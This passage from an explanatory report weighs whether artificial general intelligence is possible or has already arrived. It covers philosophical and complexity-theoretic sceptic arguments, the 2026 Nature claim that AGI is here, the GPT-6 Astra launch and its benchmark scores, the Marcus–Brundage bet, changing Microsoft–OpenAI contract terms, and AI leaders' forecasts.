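Other tests of learning have given less impressive results. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch found little evidence that they learned from experience. This test predates Astra, so it doesn't show how the latest models would do, but it does show why one kind of game isn't enough to measure learning in general. The AGI Society, a research association, also notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no test of AGI is generally accepted.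 ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

### Is there a single dimension after all?

The evidence suggests that one AI model can be smarter than another, so Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless doesn't seem to extend to comparisons between models. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The spread of the models' release dates inflates these figures, but Krakauer's analysis suggests that a strong general factor would remain without it.

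Why it exists is less clear, as with *g*. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

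Epoch sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if skills transferred freely. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 could fit either account. Its general score was only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet it did far better on the games. That might mean OpenAI had developed a separate ability, or that a small gain in general capability produces a large gain in score on the games.

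A better test would check whether scores on an unusual task, absent from every model's training data, correlate with the general factor. Outsiders can't easily design such a test because they don't know what the training data contains.

The answer matters for forecasts of AGI. In a deep world, abilities that models now lack should improve as the general score rises, even if nobody works on them directly. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately. Epoch thinks they could keep doing so for as long as the money and data last, which would still produce broad progress. But in that world, a rising general score would be little evidence of progress on an ability that its benchmarks leave out, such as remembering next week what a client said today.

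## Is some part of human intelligence beyond any machine?

If even one human ability is beyond any machine, AGI may never be achieved, however high benchmark scores rise. Philosophers and computer scientists have suggested several such abilities. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) classifies these arguments by the obstacle they depend on. Some sceptics think that no computer could reproduce a certain human ability, or that the computation would take too long. Others think that a machine could not learn the ability from a realistic amount of data, or that thinking is not computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments depend on what a machine can learn.

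### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this tacit knowledge. For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how, and hardly any cyclist can state the rule that keeps a bicycle upright.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar point against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, most AI programs applied hand-written rules to stored facts. Dreyfus argued that skilled people instead see what matters in a situation because they have a body, needs and long experience of the world. A program with a million facts would need rules to tell it which were relevant, then more rules for applying those rules, and so on.

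The computer scientist Peter Denning, known for his work on computer memory, has revived the argument. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, objects to Alan Turing's assumption that intelligence can exist without a body. His argument is roughly this:

1. Much of human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody can put into words or symbols.
2. A computer can only use what has a symbolic encoding.
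3. Therefore much of human intelligence is beyond any computer.

The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists Denning's five kinds of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. His evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which still weren't enough to give expert programs the skill of human experts.

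The problem is the second premise. A computer does need its data in symbols, but nobody has to write down the knowledge it extracts from the data. A photograph is easy to turn into numbers, even though we can't say how we recognise the person in it. A neural network trained on many photographs learns its own way of recognising people and stores it in its numerical settings. Phones now unlock by recognising their owner's face, the kind of skill Polanyi had in mind. Cyc is good evidence that Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, but a system that learns doesn't need them.

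Denning also points out that a virtuoso violinist can't describe to a beginner how to produce beautiful music. But beginners do become virtuosos through practice and correction, so players can pass on a skill without fully describing it. Denning even expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that nobody can put into words, and Denning's remaining claim is that its tacit knowledge will differ from ours.

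Dreyfus had anticipated part of this reply. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks avoided his objection to rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as we do without bodies and needs like ours. This argument is better than his objection to rules, because the data alone don't determine which cases count as similar. It also implies that machines will generalise in ways people find strange, which we can test. They sometimes do, and robots still struggle with much ordinary physical work, but neither fact shows that the problem is permanent.

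The argument identifies a practical obstacle. A nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong, or a new employee may learn whom not to contradict in meetings, but little of this knowledge is written down. A machine would need cameras, other sensors or months in the job to pick it up. The shortage of such data could delay AGI considerably, but it does not limit what computers can represent.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

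Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the mind is a kind of computer. But they say they have proved that learning to behave like a person from examples is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become unmanageable as situations grow more complex. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They apply this to reasoning, language and perception as well as to the mind as a whole.

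In their proof, an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The symbols mean the following:

- s is a situation, described in at most n bits.
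- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s.
- |Bₛ| / |B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like.
- ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as n grows, but not too fast.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. Choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time, so if a program must beat chance by a tenth of a percentage point, one that succeeds 1.1% of the time would pass. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding such a program isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low to show that even a very crude imitation of people is out of reach.

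They then connect Ingenia's task to another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. You get strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given a standard assumption.

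If Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. You would feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat this many times. If the best program beat a coin toss, a perfect one must exist; otherwise, there almost certainly isn't one. Since no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

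### What the proof leaves out

The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that are extremely hard to detect. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every such pattern. An engineer building AGI needs a method that works on the patterns in human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues never show that these are among the hard ones.

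Guerzhoy (2024) raises this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that if we replaced "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Neural networks learned to do this more than a decade ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey, which only requires averaging its pixels.

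A family of problems can be hard as a whole even though many of its members are easy. Solving a satisfiability problem means deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems, but there is one for lists in which each condition involves at most two values. Similarly, even if learning is hard in general, a learner whose built-in assumptions suit human behaviour could still succeed, as is also the case under the no-free-lunch theorems.

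One could reply that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, so human behaviour must include the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy considers somebody who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, so this failure wouldn't show that the machine lacks human-level intelligence.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that today's AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. That is hard to believe, because a chatbot gives sensible, human-like answers much of the time, while a random string of characters almost never does. The researchers say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Tougher tests may well reveal large differences from people, but a system with those differences can still do much better than chance.

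AGI also doesn't have to imitate people. A program that plays chess better than any human chooses moves that no human would, and it can learn them by playing against itself. Most definitions of AGI require a machine to do tasks well, but not to do them as a person would. Even a proof that no machine could learn to reproduce human behaviour would therefore not rule out AGI under those definitions.

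Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, the physical process that produced human beings. If producing creatures with human-level language were intractable for every physical process, our existence would be an extraordinary fluke. This makes a general barrier unlikely. But evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success is little evidence of how soon engineers will succeed.

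Guerzhoy's objection to the proof appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. It shows that van Rooij and colleagues have not settled whether human behaviour is learnable, but Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

### Does the refuted hypothesis matter?

*The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Many results about hard problems assume this hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the hardest cases of 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with up to three values in each condition, take time that grows exponentially with the number of values.

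The refutation does not affect van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which depends on a different assumption, NP ⊄ BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The assumption is that some of these problems can't be solved in polynomial time, even by a method that is allowed to make random choices and occasionally be wrong. Polynomial time means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The new method for 3-SAT is faster than exponential, but nobody has shown that it or any other method for 3-SAT takes only polynomial time. NP ⊄ BPP is unproved, but most experts believe it.

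The refutation does make it harder to say how bad "intractable" is. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps is too slow to count as polynomial, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 100, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The first method also needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 10,000. The theorem alone doesn't establish whether the number of steps becomes impractical at the problem sizes engineers care about.

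The philosopher Jerry Fodor had an older worry about complexity, called the frame problem. When we learn something new, we have to work out which of our other beliefs it affects. If my train is cancelled, I may need to change my dinner plans but not my opinion of Napoleon. Checking every belief against every other would take far too long. But people don't solve this problem perfectly, and often forget things like cancelling the restaurant booking. A machine only needs a method about as good as ours, and nobody has proved that such a method would be intractable.

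### A truth that no program can prove

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based their argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. Suppose that a program M captures everything a human mathematician can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if M is free of contradictions, there is a true statement about numbers that M can't prove.
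3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. Therefore M doesn't capture the mathematician's abilities after all, and neither does any other program.

The third step is doubtful. Gödel's theorem guarantees that the statement is true only if M is free of contradictions. We may be able to check this for a simple system, but a program that captured a human mind would be too complicated for anyone to check. It might well contain contradictions, since mathematicians make mistakes. M can itself prove that if it is free of contradictions, then the statement is true, and the mathematician may know no more than that.

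Even if the argument worked, it would have little bearing on most definitions of AGI, because a machine that couldn't prove one peculiar statement about itself could still be a better mathematician than any human.

### A machine that can do everything and understand nothing

John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is the most famous argument that computers can't understand. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes out other symbols. The rulebook is so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle later put the argument in a short form:

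1. Programs work by manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form isn't enough to produce meaning.
4. Therefore running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics can say that the man's head would then contain two minds, only one of which knew Chinese. This is a strange idea, but a rulebook that could handle any conversation would be strange too, and vastly bigger than any real book. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

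AGI forecasts don't depend on the answer. Searle assumes from the start that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so he can't point to a question it would get wrong. A machine that worked like the room could do every job in an office, satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI, and pass all the tests in the cognitive definitions. Searle would say it still didn't understand anything. But he didn't think understanding was beyond all machines, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine.

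Somebody might argue instead that a machine without understanding will fail in unfamiliar situations, which is a testable prediction about performance. Denning makes both kinds of claim when he says that language models can't know what their words mean and that making them bigger will never make their thought indistinguishable from a person's. Evidence about what the models do bears directly on the second claim, but it can't settle the first for anyone who agrees with Searle.

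The same is true of consciousness. Denning may be right that a robot violinist could not grasp how a musician feels, but the robot might still play the concerto well. *AGI Is Impossible*, an essay in the online magazine The Hinternet, makes a related mistake, which its author admits in a follow-up. It defines AGI as a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, but later drops the word "intellectual". One of its examples is small boys who say "bow" instead of "cow" to tease their mother. A machine may never share the fun of this, but few people would call it an intellectual task.

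Some religious thinkers go further and say that intelligence requires an immaterial intellect. Those in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas argue that the intellect can grasp universal ideas, such as what it is to be a triangle, while material things are always particular. They conclude that the intellect can't be material, so a machine, which is wholly material, can't have one. The philosopher James Ross gave a modern version of the argument in 1992. A calculator's past behaviour fits addition, but it also fits other rules that give different answers only for numbers too large for it to handle. Ross argued that nothing physical makes it true that the calculator is adding rather than following one of those other rules, whereas a person who adds really is adding. He concluded that human thought can't be wholly physical.

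One can reject Ross's argument by denying that people differ from calculators in this way. But even if he is right, the calculator still gives the correct total. By his argument, a machine could match every answer a person gives and still not be intelligent, so he hasn't identified anything the machine couldn't do.

Other religious sceptics do make claims about performance. In *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, an article in the Catholic magazine Crisis, Sammons (2026) compares AI to a basketball player who is the world's best dribbler but can't shoot, pass or defend. No team would want such a player. But Sammons also says that AI disproved a mathematical conjecture that had stumped experts for almost a century, and that it helped him fix his car from a few photographs. Those are very different skills, so AI is a poor match for a player with only one. We can test whether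 it still lacks skills that a general intelligence needs.

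## Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that machines already have general intelligence, and called the evidence clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had made a similar claim in a 2023 essay, because the chatbots of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do much else. People can lose their language to brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics, but he says language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models. Chen and colleagues put less weight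 on how the models acquired their abilities and more on what they can now do.

### The argument in Nature

Their argument comes to this:

1. General intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, across many fields (breadth) and with strong performance in each (depth).
2. Individual people have it, although nobody is perfect or can do everything.
3. We know this from how people talk, behave and solve problems, and not from looking inside their heads.
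4. The best language models now provide the same sort of evidence, and often more of it than we ask of a person.
5. So, unless there is a good reason to treat them differently, they have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues work from clear cases of what does and doesn't have general intelligence. A person has it, for example, but a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. They don't say exactly how much breadth and depth is enough, because they think any such threshold would be arbitrary.

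Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the evidence as three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues claimed only that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that very few people reach the third.

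Step 2 is an assumption. Chen and colleagues mention the view that even humans lack general intelligence and call it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran identifies this as the important step. Gopnik and LeCun both reject the assumption. Rejecting it weakens the argument less than one might expect, because the argument compares machines with people. If people don't have general intelligence, the conclusion is that machines match people in whatever they do have, which would still be remarkable.

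The comparison also has a weakness, because steps 1 to 5 don't include a way to add up the results if the machine is ahead on some abilities and behind on others. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post about the article, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to the question in the title is yes in one sense and no in another.

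### What can a general intelligence do without?

Chen and colleagues reply to ten objections, several of which are that language models lack something people have. They usually answer with an example of someone or something that also lacks it but that we would still call intelligent.

Language models have no body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Most models don't set their own goals, but we would still call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly and otherwise stayed silent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one. Models also make things up with confidence, as people with false memories do.

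Another objection is that a language model has a picture only of words, not of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having a model of the world just means being able to predict what would happen if things were different. By that standard, a system that can predict what would happen to a full glass if the table under it tilted has a model of at least that part of the world.

The reply about the body works against anyone who thinks intelligence requires moving limbs. But Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, points out that many people who stress the body mean that an intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did all his life.

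The reply about chess masters works if the question is how well somebody plays today. If we want to know how well they would do at a new job, the answer depends mostly on how fast they learn, which Chollet would say is what intelligence means. The reply about false memories is also incomplete. One commenter observes that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers to trust, and argues that a language model's errors are much harder to predict.

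Daniel Story objects more generally that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but when a critic names a human task that models can't do, they call the demand biased towards humans. They could avoid this problem by dropping that definition and relying on the clear cases alone. Whether a language model counts as generally intelligent would then depend on how closely it resembles those cases.

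Chen and colleagues answer the objections one at a time, which makes language models look more like generally intelligent minds than they are. Hawking could hardly move, but he remembered last week's conversations and pursued his own research for decades. The oracle has no goals, but it is never wrong. A restaurant can do without waiters, or a menu, or tables, but a place with none of the three may not be a restaurant. Chen and colleagues show that a mind could lack any one of these things and still be generally intelligent, but not that it could lack several at once, as the language models of early 2026 did.

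The article makes a good case that those models were general in the sense that separates a person from a calculator. But it doesn't show that they met its starting definition, which requires being able to do almost everything a person can do with their mind.

### Is behaviour enough?

Other critics reject step 3, the inference from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies there would behave intelligently, but nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that we have an extra reason to make the inference about other people, because we know they have brains like ours, and that we lack this reason for computers. Similarly, a quick look is enough to identify an apple in a shop, unless you know that somebody has been stocking shops with wax fruit.

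Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence and that background knowledge matters, but we also know how large a look-up table would have to be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible messages of 20 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, the table would need 10⁶² rows. No language model can be working that way, so the table doesn't explain what language models do. Maudlin replies that the size is irrelevant, and that language models themselves prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that big. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the claim in dispute.

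Vannacci (2026) gives a different reply in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*. He objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their output. We don't fully understand how the human mind works, he says, but we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text. He argues that this mechanism explains their behaviour, so we needn't suppose that they understand anything. He doesn't think AGI is impossible, but he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

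This treats two kinds of explanation as one. Training a model to predict text doesn't explain how it solves a geometry problem that wasn't in its training data. Leon Bergen, one of the Nature authors, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how such abilities emerged. Brains, similarly, are cells exchanging signals, shaped by evolution to leave descendants, but that doesn't make the idea of understanding unnecessary when we talk about people.

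Vannacci's standard would also be impossible to meet. Everything a machine does results from its mechanism, so a machine whose workings we understood completely could never qualify, whatever it achieved. If neuroscientists explained the brain as completely, people would fail the standard too.

*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) goes further than either. Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, finds the Nature definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually defined as tasks that take intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to tell real intelligence from mimicry, as defining gold as "a yellow metal" is too broad to tell it from fool's gold. In his view, mathematics and language are results of intelligence, which is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into statements and reason from one statement to another. He argues that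 computers respond only to the form of symbols, not their meaning, so we know in advance that they can only simulate intelligence, just as we know that a conjuror isn't doing real magic.

The circularity is easy to fix, since Chen and colleagues list the fields they have in mind. The conjuror analogy is more interesting, but it doesn't fit the many cognitive tasks where a good enough imitation of the result is the result. A conjuror only seems to saw an assistant in half, and the audience would find that out by looking in the box. But a proof that a computer can check line by line is a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Feser does say that models sometimes make mistakes because they don't grasp meaning, but he expects better engineering to hide this, so he names no task they will always fail. His argument, like Searle's, is about what intelligence is, and a machine could meet most definitions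 of AGI even if he were right.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". He said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

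Brockman was vaguer about what "there" meant. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He linked the new era to Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, by clicking and typing in ordinary programs. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered an early version of this ability in 2024, so what was new was how well Astra did it.

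Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious and declared within days that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, also reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with another 400,000 on the way. Huang sells these chips, which gave him a reason to make the claim but doesn't make it wrong.

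Neither man said what he meant by AGI, which counts against both statements. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Brockman could have argued that Astra met that definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically useful work. Its results would have been among the most relevant to show.

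### What Astra had been tested on

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared what was publicly known about Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the years. Apart from its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, these were some of the scores available:

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
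| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Complete office workflows | 41.4% |

Like GPT-5's 57% on the Hendrycks scale, these scores can't be read as percentages of a human worker's performance without human results for comparison. But Astra came much closer to full marks in mathematics than in the office tasks, which are more like the work OpenAI's Charter describes.

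The older proposals test a variety of abilities. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they designed it, which is close to what Vannacci wants. The Employment Test, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, requires a machine to be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The Robot Student Test requires it to attend university, and Wozniak's coffee test requires it to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

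The AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. It found that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence. A missing result is not a failure, and Astra would very probably do well in a typed conversation. But a claim to general intelligence covers many abilities, so missing tests weaken the case for it more than they would weaken the case for skill at mathematics.

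The AGI Society also separates what Astra can do from what OpenAI can do. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check. A company's collection of models can be more general than any one of them, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness even though none of its doctors can do so alone.

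### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to a list he had already published. In December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage thinks it will. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet, Brundage's stakes would be worth accepting only for someone who put the chance of AI succeeding above about 91%.

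Both men agreed in advance that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in AGI. They sorted the tasks by the kind of person who can do them.

| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text; write an accurate and engaging short biography or obituary; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
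| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The very best | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide the bet. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but engineers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage put that at roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They left out physical tasks, so the bet doesn't depend on robots.

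The threshold of eight is higher than it looks, because only six tasks are within reach of ordinary adults and experts. A system therefore has to manage at least two of the last four. Even if it can turn proofs into checkable form, it still needs to produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of the highest class. Hardly any human would pass, so the list tests level of ability as well as breadth. A machine could do every task on it that an educated adult can and still fall one short.

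Marcus also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires long-term memory, which isn't on his list with Brundage. A system could pass either standard and fail the other. The judges will also have to do a lot of interpretation. For OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, for example, they would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, and whether the model that found it and the model that checked it count as one system.

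### What a declaration used to be worth

Brockman could call AGI a spiritual concept in September 2026 partly because the term no longer had a legal function. Microsoft (2025) described how much still depended on AGI under the October 2025 agreement. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the terms that replaced that agreement.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the technology can do |
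| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No AGI condition announced |
| Selling OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud service until AGI | Through any cloud service |

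Under the 2025 terms, an early verdict that AGI had arrived would have let OpenAI stop sharing its revenue, sell its models through Microsoft's competitors and keep its new research methods to itself. Microsoft would have lost from each of these changes, so it would have wanted a stricter definition of AGI than OpenAI would. That made an independent panel sensible, though the announcement didn't say what standard the panel would apply.

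The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Like Willison, Mary Jo Foley (2026) interprets it as the end of the clause in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Brockman confirmed this at the September briefing, saying that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. A declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft a great deal of money a year earlier, but now it would change nothing between the two companies. OpenAI no longer has that contractual reason to declare AGI too early, but it also no longer has to satisfy a panel.

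### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, we decide the ability was only mechanical. Chess counted as a sign of thought until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The Turing test had been the best-known standard for machine intelligence for 75 years, but the news that GPT-4.5 had passed it in 2025 drew little attention. A friend of the writer says in the article that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike.

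The accusation is partly fair, but changing a test isn't always cheating. Chollet argued that skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine, so it was right to drop chess as a test. It would be cheating to find such faults only in the tests that machines pass, and never name a test that would settle the matter.

Marcus can't easily be accused of changing his standard. He and Brundage wrote down their tasks, threshold and deadline almost two years before Astra, and he was still using the same list in September 2026. The early standards for AGI weren't all low, either. Gubrud, who first used the phrase, wanted a system that could take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation, and a score of 41.4% on office workflows doesn't show that a system can do that.

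Companies have changed their definitions of AGI too. In eight years OpenAI has defined it as outperforming people at most valuable work, then as earning about $100 billion in profits, then as whatever a panel decides, and then as a spiritual concept. Each definition suited the company's business at the time, though they didn't get steadily easier to meet, since the profit test might have been harder to pass than the Charter's. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders also set the bar too high, by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning because customers would pay for them. Musser argues that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance to keep them apart, but the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

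虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, treats the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived as evidence that it hasn't. It notes that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers about how close the company was, and argues that people would have stopped arguing if AGI had really arrived. But people who use a word differently can keep arguing even when all the relevant facts are known. For example, astronomers know Pluto's size and orbit very precisely, and people still argue about whether it is a planet.

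## When do AI company leaders expect AGI, and how good is their record?

Six well-known people at AI companies have made forecasts that mostly fall before 2030, but they are not forecasts of the same thing.

| Who | Date of statement | Milestone | When | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Recent progress |
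| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks a typical person can | 50% chance by 2028 | Growth in computing power and data |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | AGI, with no fixed threshold | End of 2026 | New models that make discoveries |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Likely if current trends last another year or two | Scaling laws |
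| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Speed of progress |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no date | Early signs of AI improving itself |

### Hassabis brings his date forward

At the start of 2026, Hassabis was one of the more cautious company heads. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade and estimated that it was five to ten years away. He thought it might require one or two more breakthroughs, and said current systems fell short in learning from a few examples, learning continually, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning.

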